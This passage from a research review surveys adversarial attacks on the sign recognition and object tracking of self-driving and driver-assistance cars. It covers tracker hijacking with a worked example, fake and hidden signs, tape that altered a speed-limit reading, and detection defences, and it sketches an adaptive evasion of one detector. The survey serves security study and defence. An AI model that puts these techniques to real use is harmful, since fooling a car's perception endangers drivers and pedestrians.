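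Hiding a sign after the car has accepted it takes a more drastic change. In *RACF* (2026), the car brakes for a stop sign once it has accumulated enough detections. The attack starts only after a stable detection and covers the sign with a patch for 0.5 to 3 seconds, or roughly 10 to 60 frames at the system's processing speed. The attack's success depended mainly on how much of the sign the patch covered, and the main test used patches covering 90% to 100% of it, so a plain sheet would probably work as well.

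A fake sign has to be detected for long enough that the tracker accepts it and the car responds. Ma and colleagues included an older type of generated picture with the word "STOP" in their comparison with DiffSign. It fooled eight detectors in 46% of simulated images on average but never stopped the car in ten simulated drives.

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) kept a weak pattern in view for longer. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put it on the clothes of simulated pedestrians in CARLA. One pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs. They then had two pedestrians each wear half of the picture, with the halves lined up in the camera's view. The pair also failed to stop the car when they stood still, but when they walked along the road at about the car's speed, it stopped in up to 50% of runs.

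The picture's size mattered as well as time. The same picture stopped the car when the researchers put it on a stop-sign pole and when they enlarged a pedestrian until the picture was as big as a sign. A roadside poster can be large, so it does not need to move with the car.

Newer driving systems can also make errors that last several frames. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested patches against vision-language models, which produce driving decisions from camera images and text. The errors lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average, long enough to defeat a rule that requires three to five matching frames. In a tracker with H = 6 and R = 60, errors of that length could create a false object but would be far too short to delete a real one.

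### Dragging a track away

An attacker who can control where the detector places a box can mislead the tracker instead of outlasting it. Jia and colleagues used the tracker's error correction to pull a track off its object, an attack they called tracker hijacking. The adversarial pattern has to suppress the real box and produce a similar one slightly to the side. The false box must be close enough to the track's predicted position for the tracker to accept the match, but far enough away to give the track a false speed.

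A simplified example shows how this can work in two frames. Suppose the real box is 100 pixels wide and stays at position 0. The tracker accepts matches with an IoU of at least 0.3. After each match, the filter moves the track halfway to the detected box and adds 30% of the gap to the track's speed.

1. In the first frame, the false box appears at 50 pixels. Its IoU with the prediction is 0.33, so the tracker accepts it. The track moves to 25 pixels with a speed of 15 pixels per frame, and the next prediction is 40. If the attack ended here, the real box would still overlap the prediction with an IoU of 0.43, and the track would recover.
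2. In the second frame, the false box appears at 90 pixels, again 50 from the prediction. The track moves to 65 with a speed of 30, and the next prediction is 95.
3. In the third frame, the attack stops and the real box reappears at 0. Its IoU with the prediction is only 0.03, so the tracker treats it as a new object.

The old track keeps drifting for up to R frames, and the tracker doesn't output the real object until it has H detections of it. With R = 60 and H = 6, two frames of attack can leave a phantom object for two seconds and hide the real one for 0.2 seconds.

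Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 driving clips chosen from 100 random clips in the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset. In ten, they tried to move the track of a parked vehicle into the car's path. In the other ten, they tried to move the track of a vehicle ahead off the road. They edited the video digitally and used YOLO v3 as the detector.

The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average, and moving a parked vehicle into the road took fewer frames than moving a vehicle out of it. With three frames, it succeeded close to 100% of the time. An attack that only hid the vehicle succeeded at most 25% of the time unless it lasted for R frames. Successes with fewer frames came from cases in which the car changed direction while the vehicle was hidden, so the reappearing box no longer matched the prediction.

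Other researchers had trouble reproducing the high rate. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of attack against Baidu Apollo's tracker and succeeded in only 24.8% of cases with three detectors and 8.3% with a fourth, YOLOX. The optimization had to erase one box and create another at the same time. Depending on the balance between the two goals, the vehicle's box disappeared without a replacement, hardly anything changed, or several boxes appeared.

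ControlLoc first chooses the best place for the patch. It then optimizes the patch one task at a time, first getting the detector to replace the real box with a false one, then adjusting the false box's position and shape. It returns to the first task whenever the replacement fails. The attack succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests across four detectors and four trackers, and needed 2.8 frames on average. Ma and colleagues also printed 74 cm patches, put them on the back of a real car and filmed it outdoors, where the hijacking worked in 77.5% of tests. When they fed the resulting tracks into a simulated car running Baidu Apollo, it crashed or made an unnecessary emergency stop in 81.3% of runs. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker, since most trackers match boxes similarly.

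### What carries over to a roadside sign

These hijacking experiments targeted vehicles, whose position determines whether the car has to brake. A sign's position matters less than its presence and meaning. If an attacker hijacked a stop sign's track, the old track would still be labeled as a stop sign, and the real sign would get a new track after 0.2 seconds. The car would briefly track two stop signs, which is unlikely to make it drive through the junction. The false position could matter more in a system like Qualcomm's, which ignores signs that seem to belong to another road.

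Splitting a track would help an attacker more if the car votes on labels. Suppose the car reads a stop sign correctly in 80 frames and misreads it as a speed limit in the last 40. On one track, the stop sign wins by 80 votes to 40. If the track breaks between the two stretches, the new track contains only wrong labels. An attack too weak to win the vote over the whole approach could therefore win it on the new track. The published hijacking experiments did not test this on signs, but Moutahir's recordings show that sign tracks can break without any attack.

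There are practical obstacles to using a ControlLoc patch on a traffic sign. The patch covered about 12% of the vehicle's area in the digital tests. The printed version was almost as wide as a 76 cm stop sign, so an attacker would have to cover nearly the whole face of the sign or put the patch beside it. The pattern would also have to shift the bounding box for a few frames and then stop, but a printed pattern stays in place for the whole approach.

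Ju and colleagues' fixed vehicle camouflage moves the detected box as the viewing angle changes. It shifted the detected position by an average of 0.12 m in the first frame, 0.29 m in the second and 0.52 m in the third. It depended on a clear change of angle, which occurs with a roadside sign only at close range. When the researchers stopped selecting scenes for a large change, the hard-braking rate fell from 57.5% to 35% with one set of driving software and from 65% to 52% with another. The camouflage also worked poorly on detectors it was not made for, shifting the position by at most 0.13 m in the third frame.

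Some attacks mislead the tracker without altering the detector's output. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a person or vehicle moves close to another and changes speed so that the tracker swaps their identities. This always worked against SORT in simulation and up to 93% of the time against five other trackers. Simple maneuvers by people succeeded in up to 45% of real-world tests. The method requires a moving attacker of the same type as the target, which for a road sign would mean carrying a second sign past it.

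Attackers who can edit the camera image have more options. Wu and colleagues made detectors produce many false boxes in simulated driving, and four common trackers failed to filter them out. In the worst case, there were 8.7 errors for every real object. Using one fixed perturbation for all frames was less effective, partly because most of its false objects were birds or chairs, which a vehicle tracker can discard. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacked trackers that learn what to remember about each object instead of using fixed values of H and R. On crowd video, it lowered one such tracker's combined score for detection and linking from 62.5 to 46.9. Both attacks assume far more control over the image than a sticker on a sign gives.

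Because signs stand still, a sign tracker can also use a check that does not work for vehicles or pedestrians. The car's own speed and steering determine how a sign should move across the image, so the tracker can reject a match if the box drifts in a way that no fixed object could. This would make hijacking harder, but it would not help against a SysAdv sign, which keeps the tracker from accepting it before the car has to brake.

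## What production cars do with a sign they have seen once

The trackers in the driving simulations delete an object after a fixed number of missed frames, usually within two or three seconds. Wang and colleagues found that three of the four production cars they tested keep a sign much longer, until the car has driven past it. In those cars, one clear detection of a sign can outweigh any number of later frames in which the sign is not detected.

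### Three hiding attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues tested four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars exactly, so they say only that the four are among five models, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognizes only stop signs, two recognize only speed limits, and one recognizes both.

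The team tested RP2, SIB and FTE, three printed hiding attacks that had already fooled unfamiliar models in physical tests. None of the original developers had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks. On the models the attacks were designed for, the rebuilt versions succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of frames, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers.

The cars' software is secret, so the team made each pattern using two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Three attacks, two substitute models and five pairings of car and sign type gave 30 combinations.

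The team ran the tests on the roof of an empty parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each drive began about 50 m from the sign, too far away for the car to detect a clean one, and the car moved at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof. The team drove each combination three times. The signs were there only for the tests, so they could not have been on any map the car used.

Wang and colleagues judged attacks by what the driver sees on the car's display. A hiding attack succeeded if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it. A stop sign has to appear before the car reaches it, whereas the cars show a new speed limit only when they are halfway past the sign, because the limit begins to apply there.

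The cars showed every clean sign. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two, RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLO v5, worked in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that recognizes both sign types. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models in the original papers. FTE had the highest rate in those papers, 89.8%, but never worked on the cars.

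The 51.6% average comes from detections by openly available models, while the 6.67% average is a share of combinations judged from the car's display. Because the two averages measure different things, some of the drop would appear even if the cars used the same detectors as the original papers.

Three runs per combination are also few, since an attack that works on half of all drives would fail all three one time in eight. But the 28 failed combinations add up to 84 drives without a success. If each drive independently had a 10% chance of success, 84 failures in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 7,000, so most of these prints probably work very rarely or never.

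Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate counts all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. If the untested brand was Toyota, the largest of the five, the share falls to about 19%, and even that assumes all models of a brand use the same software.

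### The memory test

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the team tested how long each car keeps a sign in memory. They parked the car, held up a clean sign at the roadside for 1 or 3 seconds, and took it away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been.

Three of the four cars still reacted to the missing sign. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot, and the stop sign stayed there until the car had passed. This happened in all three runs at every setting, even when the sign had been visible for 1 second and gone for 60. The fourth car, which recognizes only stop signs, did not retain the sign in any run.

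Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization because the car stores the sign's position along with its type and clears the record when it passes that position, regardless of how much time has gone by.

The car accepted the sign on first detection instead of requiring consensus across the approach. At 30 frames a second, it saw the sign in about 30 frames and then an empty roadside in 1,800. A majority vote over that period would have rejected the sign by a wide margin. Additional frames of the empty spot, recorded as the car drove toward it, did not change the result either.

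A car may still require several matching frames before it first accepts a sign, since a 1-second display could satisfy a required hit count of up to about 30. The test shows that missing detections don't count against a sign, but not what happens when the car reads "stop" in some frames and "45" in others. A car could ignore frames with no detection and still take a vote among the labels it reads, which would help against misreading attacks but not against hiding or appearing ones.

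### How short a look is enough

Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019), in *MobilBye*, measured how long a sign must be visible for a production system to report it. They tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera and small display that owners can add to a car. They fitted it to a Renault Captur and drove at about 25 km/h toward a white screen onto which they projected a speed limit sign. The system reported the sign when it appeared for 100 milliseconds, but not when it appeared for less time.

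They suspect that the camera's frame rate causes the lower limit. But if the camera records 30 frames a second, 100 milliseconds covers about three frames, and a flash half as long would still show up in one or two. Requiring two or three detections before accepting a sign would also explain the result.

In a second test, a drone carried the projector through a city, and the system reported a limit of 90 km/h on a 30 km/h road. Apparently it didn't check whether the new limit was plausible for the road. The system also accepted a black and white version of the sign.

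In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) extended the work to two generations of the Tesla Model X's driver-assistance computer. In one experiment, they inserted a stop sign into a few frames of a video on a digital billboard, and the Tesla stopped. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, 0.42 seconds (about 13 frames at 30 frames a second) was enough to fool the Tesla reliably, and an eighth of a second (about 4 frames) was enough for the Mobileye device.

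The cars in these tests were shown ordinary pictures of signs, which any working detector should recognize. The results are therefore weak evidence about adversarial patterns, but they show how few frames a car may need to accept a fake sign. A car that takes 4.5 seconds to drive the last 50 m to a sign could accept it in the first tenth of that time.

### A score for cars that remember

Testing on real cars is slow and expensive, so Wang and colleagues derived two formulas that estimate system-level success from the per-frame rates researchers already measure on open models. SysHA is for hiding attacks and SysAA is for appearing attacks.

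Suppose the detector can first find a clean sign at distance d. The car moves at speed v and needs to detect the sign for a time t before memorizing it. During that time it travels v × t, so the approach contains

m = d / (v × t)

chances to memorize the sign. A hiding attack has to succeed at every one of them. If its chance of success is f₁ in the first stretch of road, f₂ in the second and so on, and the stretches are independent, its chance of success over the whole approach is the product f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m. An appearing attack needs only one success. It fails only if it fails in every stretch, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m).

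Researchers usually measure success in n stretches of fixed length, such as 5 m, that don't match the memorization stretches. Each measured rate then has to stand for m/n memorization stretches, which gives the final formulas:

SysHA = Π fᵢ^(m/n), for i from 1 to n

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n), for i from 1 to n

If a car has five chances to memorize a sign as it approaches, and an attack has a 50% success rate at each, the overall success rate depends on the type of attack. A hiding attack has to work all five times, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, while an appearing attack has to work only once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. The usual per-frame measure would score both at 50%.

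Wang and colleagues then printed the three hiding attacks again, filmed them outdoors at up to 30 m, and calculated both scores. They averaged SysHA over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over 20 values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. The transfer columns are averages over six models that the attacks were not made for:

| Attack | Original model, per frame | Original model, SysHA | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, SysHA |
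|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Against a car that remembers signs, an attack's success depends mostly on the stretch where it hides the sign least often. RP2 hid the sign in only 10% of frames from 10 m to 5 m, and detecting it there is enough for such a car. SIB hid the sign in at least 56.6% of frames in every 5 m stretch, so it kept about half of its score.

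Using a product also keeps SysHA from being inflated by distances at which the detector misses even clean signs. In the earlier simulation study, the detector that RP2 was designed for missed clean signs beyond 20 m. Counting those distances as successes raises RP2's per-frame average, which would be only 35% over the last 20 m, but multiplying by a success rate of 100% leaves SysHA unchanged.

The new scores also reverse some comparisons. Judged by single frames, SIB's hiding attack was about three times as effective on its original model as the same team's appearing attack. With memory included, the appearing attack scored 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%. On unfamiliar models, the appearing attack scored 64.2% and the hiding attack 12.4%.

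Zhao and colleagues' nested poster design, which combines near and far patterns, loses much of its value in the same way. When Wang and colleagues added it to an RP2 poster, the per-frame success rate rose from under 70% to over 80%. SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler poster already worked for at least one stretch of nearly every approach.

### What the formulas assume

Multiplying the rates is correct only if success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. On a real approach it isn't, because the print, the car and the weather stay the same. In the extreme case where an attack works in all five stretches or in none, both attacks in the example above have a 50% chance of success. With the copying model from the discussion of voting and a correlation of 0.5, the hiding attack succeeds in 27% of approaches and the appearing attack in 73%. Memory still favors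 the appearing attack, but by much less than when the rates are multiplied, which gives 3.1% and 96.9%.

The road tests point to strong dependence. If every combination had a 12.6% chance of success on each drive (the average SysHA for transfer attacks), about ten of the 30 would give mixed results over three drives. Instead, every combination either worked all three times or failed all three times, so the outcome seems to depend mainly on how well a print suits a particular car and very little on luck during the drive.

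The transfer scores fit this too. For RP2, the average SysHA was higher on unfamiliar models (14.5%) than on the original model (6.6%), although the per-frame rate was lower. Applying the formula to the averaged per-frame rates would give a slightly lower score than for the original model. The actual average was probably higher because the print made one or two of the six models miss the sign at almost every distance and did poorly on the rest.

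A second assumption concerns f, which should be the chance that the car fails to memorize the sign over a whole stretch. Researchers instead measure the share of frames in which the attack hides the sign, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a stretch has 20 frames and the attack has an independent 50% chance of hiding the sign in each, so the formula uses 50% for f. The attack succeeds in only 0.02% of stretches if the car needs three detections to memorize the sign, but almost always succeeds if the car needs all 20.

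The score also depends heavily on t, and the team established only that t is at most 1 second. With the RP2 rates at 25 mph, the formula gives about 11% if t is 1 second, 1% if it is half a second, and practically zero if it is a tenth of a second, as it was for the Mobileye device. The score hides this spread because it averages over 20 values of t.

A slower car also gets more chances to memorize the sign. A 50 m approach takes 22 seconds at 5 mph, which gives the car 22 one-second chances, compared with four or five at 25 mph. By the formula, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second would succeed on 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 62% at 25 mph. The parking-roof tests may therefore understate how well hiding attacks work at ordinary speeds, though the difference shrinks if success depends more on the print and the car than on chance.

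Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that SysAA is never lower than SysHA when the per-frame rates are equal. They expand SysAA into a sum over every set of stretches in which the attack succeeds (the power set), with SysHA as one term. The expansion requires the chances of success and failure in each stretch to add up to 1. With the exponent m/n, they become f^(m/n) and (1 − f)^(m/n), which add up to 1 for every f only if m/n = 1. For one measured stretch with f = 0.5 and m = 2, SysAA is 0.75, but the expansion gives 0.25.

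The inequality itself is true whenever m is at least 1, and another route proves it. Let a be the average of the rates fᵢ. The geometric mean of a set of numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean, so

Π fᵢ^(m/n) ≤ a^m and Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n) ≤ (1 − a)^m

If m is at least 1, then a^m + (1 − a)^m is at most a + (1 − a) = 1, so SysHA ≤ SysAA. If m is below 1, the car passes the sign before it has time to memorize it, and the formulas are no longer useful.

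The basic point doesn't even need independence. An event can't be less likely to happen at least once than to happen every time.

### The car that forgot

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed on production cars. Their own results limit how much it can explain:

| Car and sign | Remembers the sign | Attack combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
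| Car 2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The only car in the group without memory resisted all six attacks, so something else must have protected it. The only car that any attack fooled was one that remembers stop signs. If memory were the main protection, the car without it should have been the easiest to fool. However, these results are weak evidence that memory does nothing, because only one car lacked it.

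A simpler explanation is that most of the patterns did not transfer. A print designed to fool YOLO v5 may not affect a different network with different training data. If the car reads the sign correctly in nearly every frame, any reasonable rule for combining frames will accept that reading. Memory would then matter only for prints that work in only some frames. Nobody outside the manufacturers can see the per-frame outputs, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

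The two successes are more alarming given the car's memory. To keep the stop sign off the display, each print had to prevent the car from memorizing the sign at any point in a 22-second drive, and each did so in all three drives. For RP2, the original paper had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. Wang and colleagues speculate that the manufacturer may have set a high threshold for stop signs to avoid false alarms, or that the car uses an older network. A high threshold, like any strict rule, would make hiding attacks easier.

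### Altered signs on single cars

An earlier test on a production car had more success. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) made adversarial speed limit signs meant to be misread and drove one unnamed car past them on a test track in the Negev desert. The car ran several laps at 30–70 km/h, in different lane positions and changing light. The researchers took its readings directly from the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's electronic parts.

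To select the signs beforehand, they first generated about 1,500 altered signs with a version of EOT. They showed these on a television screen, photographed them from distances of 7–15 m and angles of up to 45°, and ran the photos through a classifier that they had not used to make the signs. They kept about 100 signs that fooled the classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the clean version correctly. From these they chose a smaller set by hand and printed it at full size.

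About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The researchers counted a sign as successful if the car showed the speed limit they had aimed for or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute. They had not expected the freezing and could not explain it. They counted a sign as a failure if the car showed nothing, although Wang and colleagues would count that as a successful hiding attack.

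The 40% success rate is for signs that had already passed a demanding test, so it can't be compared directly with the 6.67%. It does show that some patterns survive a production car's processing at normal speeds, whatever combination rule the car used. Screening on a second model from many positions probably helped, since it removed patterns that worked on only one network or from only one viewpoint.

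Jia and colleagues, who designed FTE, also tried it on an unnamed 2021 car that recognizes only speed limits. They altered a 40 km/h sign in two ways, once to hide it and once to make the car read it as any other sign. In both cases the car did not show the 40 after passing the sign. They don't report that it showed another limit, so the car may have simply failed to read the sign in the second case too. They told Wang and colleagues that they tried each attack only once.

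The best-known attack ultimately needed no optimization. In 2020, the security company McAfee reported tests on two 2016 Teslas with an older Mobileye camera. Its researchers began with four stickers on a 35 mph sign and kept removing them. They found that a single strip of black tape about two inches long, extending the middle bar of the 3, was enough to make the car display 85 mph. When the driver then switched on cruise control in a certain way, the car began to accelerate toward 85, and the driver braked.

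Waiting for more frames would probably not have helped here, because the tape changes the digit's shape at every distance from which the car can read it. McAfee also tested a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera. That car read the sign correctly, but McAfee describes the test as very limited.

An attack on the camera itself works in every frame. In a preliminary test for *The Translucent Patch* (2020), a red film over the front camera of a Tesla Model X kept the car from detecting a stop sign. The film moves with the car, so its effect changes little with distance or viewing angle, but an attacker would need access to the car.

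### Fake signs and conflicting readings

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on their cars, so their prediction that memory helps appearing attacks came from the formulas. Ma and colleagues later used their DiffSign posters to test appearing attacks on two production cars from leading brands. One car doesn't recognize stop signs, so they made a fake 5 km/h speed limit sign. For the other car, they also made a fake "children crossing" sign.

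The researchers drove each car past each poster ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead or to the side. One of them watched the displays from the back seat. Between runs they drove the car away until its memory had cleared, because a remembered sign would have counted as a new success. The cars displayed the fake signs in 97% of runs.

This agrees with the prediction but doesn't prove that memory was responsible. On open models, the fake 5 km/h sign worked in 98% of frames on YOLO v5 and 84% on Faster R-CNN. If it did as well on the cars, it would also have passed a majority vote across frames. A poster that works in only a fifth of frames would be a better test, because it should fool a car that remembers signs but not one that uses a majority vote.

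Cars also accept fake signs that nobody optimized to fool a detector. *bAdvertisement* (2022) hid a traffic sign in a printed advertisement, and the Mobileye 630 PRO reported it as real. The paper also cites a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt.

The effect of memory on misreading attacks depends on what the car does when a later reading contradicts an earlier one. Wang and colleagues describe two possibilities. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work while the car is still far from the sign. If a new reading replaces the old one, a speed limit attack has to work close to the sign, because the car shows the limit only as it passes. With a stop sign, the driver might see the right sign and the wrong one in turn, or both at once.

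GhostStripe2, the flickering-light attack, is weakest when the sign first comes into view, so it would work better against a car that updates its reading than against one that keeps its first reading. McAfee's tape works against both. Nobody has published a test of whether production cars keep or update their first reading, although it would need only two different, unaltered signs, shown one after the other at the same spot.

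Most newer experiments do not test a production car's own software. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) lists a Tesla Model Y as the victim, but the car only carried a dashcam, and the researchers ran the video through open models. Kühr and colleagues tested their infrared display on open classifiers. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) used small robot cars, on which attacks worked best at 1–2 m/s.

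## Detectors that use several frames to flag an attack

A car can vote across frames on whether someone has tampered with a sign, rather than on what the sign says. When Kaur and colleagues filmed stop signs with adversarial stickers, the sign classifier was right in only 1.6% of frames, so a vote on its labels would have misread the sign. Their tamper detector correctly flagged 97.3% of the same frames as attacked, so a vote on its output would have caught the attack.

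### A brightness test on every frame

The detector, VisionGuard\*, relies on the observation that an adversarial pattern often loses its effect when the image changes slightly, while a genuine sign still reads the same. It works as follows:

1. The classifier assigns a probability to every sign type in the original image x.
2. The program brightens the image, and the classifier does the same for the brightened version x′.
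3. The program measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(x, x′) = Σ g_c(x) × ln[g_c(x) / g_c(x′)], where g_c is the probability of sign type c. Since D depends on the order of the two images, the program calculates it both ways and keeps the smaller value.
4. If this value is above a threshold τ, the frame counts as attacked.
5. If at least half of the frames in a sliding window count as attacked, the detector flags the sign.

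Suppose the classifier gives a sign a 90% chance of being a 35 mph limit and a 10% chance of being a stop sign, and brightening the image changes these to 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.79 in one direction and 1.03 in the other, and the score is the smaller value, 0.79. If brightening only moves the probabilities from 95% and 5% to 85% and 15%, the score is 0.05. For a classifier of American signs, Kaur and colleagues set τ at 0.43, so the detector would flag the first image and pass the second.

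They chose the threshold τ using a separate set of photos of clean and attacked signs. At 0.43, the test caught 80% of the attacked signs in that set and wrongly flagged 19% of the clean ones. For a classifier of German signs, a threshold of 0.78 caught 95% and wrongly flagged 4%. The stickers in both the photos and the later videos came from the same attack, RP2, so the results do not show how well the thresholds work against other attacks.

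### How many frames the vote needs

Kaur and colleagues also give a condition under which the vote is more accurate than a single frame. Let p be the chance that the test is right about one frame. If p is above 0.5 and the results are independent from frame to frame, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a majority of L frames is wrong:

P(majority wrong) ≤ 2 × exp(−L × (2p − 1)² / 2)

The vote is better than a single frame if this limit is below 1 − p, which gives

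L > 2 × [ln 2 − ln(1 − p)] / (2p − 1)²

At p = 0.6, the right-hand side is 2 × 1.609 / 0.04 = 80.5, so the condition requires 81 frames. At p = 0.9, it is 2 × 2.996 / 0.64 = 9.4, or 10 frames. A caption in the paper gives 40.24 and 4.69, half the formula's values, probably because someone left out the factor of 2.

The formula guarantees an improvement only above a certain number of frames, but this condition is much stricter than necessary. If frames are independent and each is classified correctly with probability p, a majority vote of three is right 64.8% of the time at p = 0.6 and 97.2% at p = 0.9. A weak single-frame test would be almost useless if it needed 81 frames, because a car at 25 mph covers about 30 m in that time at 30 frames a second.

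Assuming independence is the more serious problem, since frames of the same sign tend to share their errors. A test that is 90% accurate on average could be wrong about nearly every frame of a few signs, and using more frames would not correct the results for those signs.

### Results on filmed signs

Kaur and colleagues tested the detector on smartphone videos of stop, yield and 35 mph signs, recorded in daylight at 30 frames a second. The videos averaged 12 seconds and started about 15 m from the sign. The table gives the share of frames that the classifier and the detector judged correctly, using the classifier of American signs:

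| Sign | Classifier | Detector, single frame | Detector, 30-frame vote | Detector, all past frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, clean | 93.8% | 87.4% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| 35 mph, clean | 93.8% | 85.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| Yield, clean | 99.2% | 92.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, attacked | 1.6% | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 35 mph, attacked | 0.5% | 95.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Yield, attacked | 22.3% | 86.3% | 90.2% | 83.3% |

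Voting helped most with false alarms. On the clean 35 mph sign, the share of frames wrongly flagged fell from 14.6% to 1.4%. With the classifier for German signs, the detector's accuracy on attacked stop signs rose from 77.2% to 97.2%.

The attacked yield sign is the exception. A 30-frame vote raised accuracy from 86.3% to 90.2%, but a vote over all past frames lowered it to 83.3%. A single video may explain the drop, since five videos judged correctly throughout and one judged wrongly throughout would give 83.3%. If the test failed for the first few seconds of that video, a vote over all past frames could stay wrong until the end, while a 30-frame window would drop the early errors after a second.

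The videos also gave the detector far more frames than a car would get. A 12-second video has about 360 frames, but a car at 25 mph covers 15 m in 1.3 seconds and records about 40. The car would cover most of that distance while recording a 30-frame window. The test is fast enough for a camera that records 30 frames per second, since it takes 0.018 seconds per image and the vote adds almost no time.

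Kaur and colleagues did not report an adaptive attack, but one seems feasible. The usual EOT optimization can already include changes in brightness, so an attacker could add the detector's brightness change and optimize the pattern to make the classifier give the same wrong label before and after it. The score would then be low in every frame, and the sign would pass the vote as clean. The pattern might have to be larger or more visible, but the published tests do not show by how much.

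### Checking the label against the object's motion

*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, a detector that checks whether an object's motion fits its label, without using the pixels. If the software labels the car ahead as a person while both cars are travelling at 40 mph, the label is probably wrong.

PercepGuard takes a sequence of boxes from the tracker, each described by its center, height and width. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier steps, predicts the type of object from the boxes alone. If its prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. A second version also gives the network the car's own speed and the object's relative speed.

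Man and colleagues tested the first version on BDD100K, a set of recorded drives, and the second on scenes from the CARLA simulator. In both, they digitally added patches that made the detector label a car as a person. The adaptive attacker knew the recurrent network's internals and also tried to reshape the boxes to resemble a person's. The table shows how many of the mislabeled objects PercepGuard caught:

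| Data | Attack | Inputs the attacker controls | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, boxes only | Patch, not adaptive | Camera | 100% |
| BDD100K, boxes only | Patch, adaptive | Camera | 85.7% |
| BDD100K, boxes only | Over half of the image, adaptive | Camera | 42.4% |
| CARLA, boxes and speeds | Patch, adaptive | Camera | 99.4% |
| CARLA, boxes and speeds | Over half of the image, adaptive | Camera | 96.9% |
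| CARLA, boxes and speeds | Patch, adaptive | Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| CARLA, boxes and speeds | Patch, adaptive | Camera, speed sensor and LiDAR | 72.7% |

The patches in these rows measured 60 by 60 pixels in an image 416 pixels wide, large enough to cover the back of most cars in BDD100K. Man and colleagues credit the speed data with raising detection from 86% to 99%, but the two figures come from different datasets and networks. They give no result for the same adaptive attack in CARLA without the speed data, so it is unclear how much of the gain the data explains.

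The team tested PercepGuard on real roads and in a parking garage. They mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a truck to display attack patterns and followed it in a car with a dashcam. In other runs, a projector in the car cast the patterns onto the truck. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. The two it missed were pictures of people, shown while both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible walking speed.

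PercepGuard needs about five frames for a stable answer, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. However, both test datasets have only five frames a second, so five frames span about 0.8 seconds, or 9 m of road at 25 mph. At a higher frame rate, five frames would show much less movement.

### Why motion says little about which sign it is

Some of the pictures on the truck were stop signs, and PercepGuard flagged every one that the detector recognized, because a stop sign shouldn't move along the road. The same check might catch the stop-sign pattern that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues put on the clothes of simulated pedestrians.

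A sticker on a real sign doesn't change how the sign moves. A stop sign and a speed limit sign with the same outline and position would have the same boxes in every frame, so a network that sees only boxes and speeds couldn't tell them apart. Man and colleagues didn't test swaps between sign types, and their CARLA data put all traffic signs in a single class. American speed limit signs are taller than they are wide, which might reveal a misread stop sign, but their shape wouldn't reveal a misread speed limit, since the outline is the same whatever the number.

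Motion can reveal the size of a sign, though. With focal length f and distance D, a sign of width L appears w = f × L / D pixels wide. If the car approaches at a constant speed v from distance D₀, then

1/w = (D₀ − v × t) / (f × L)

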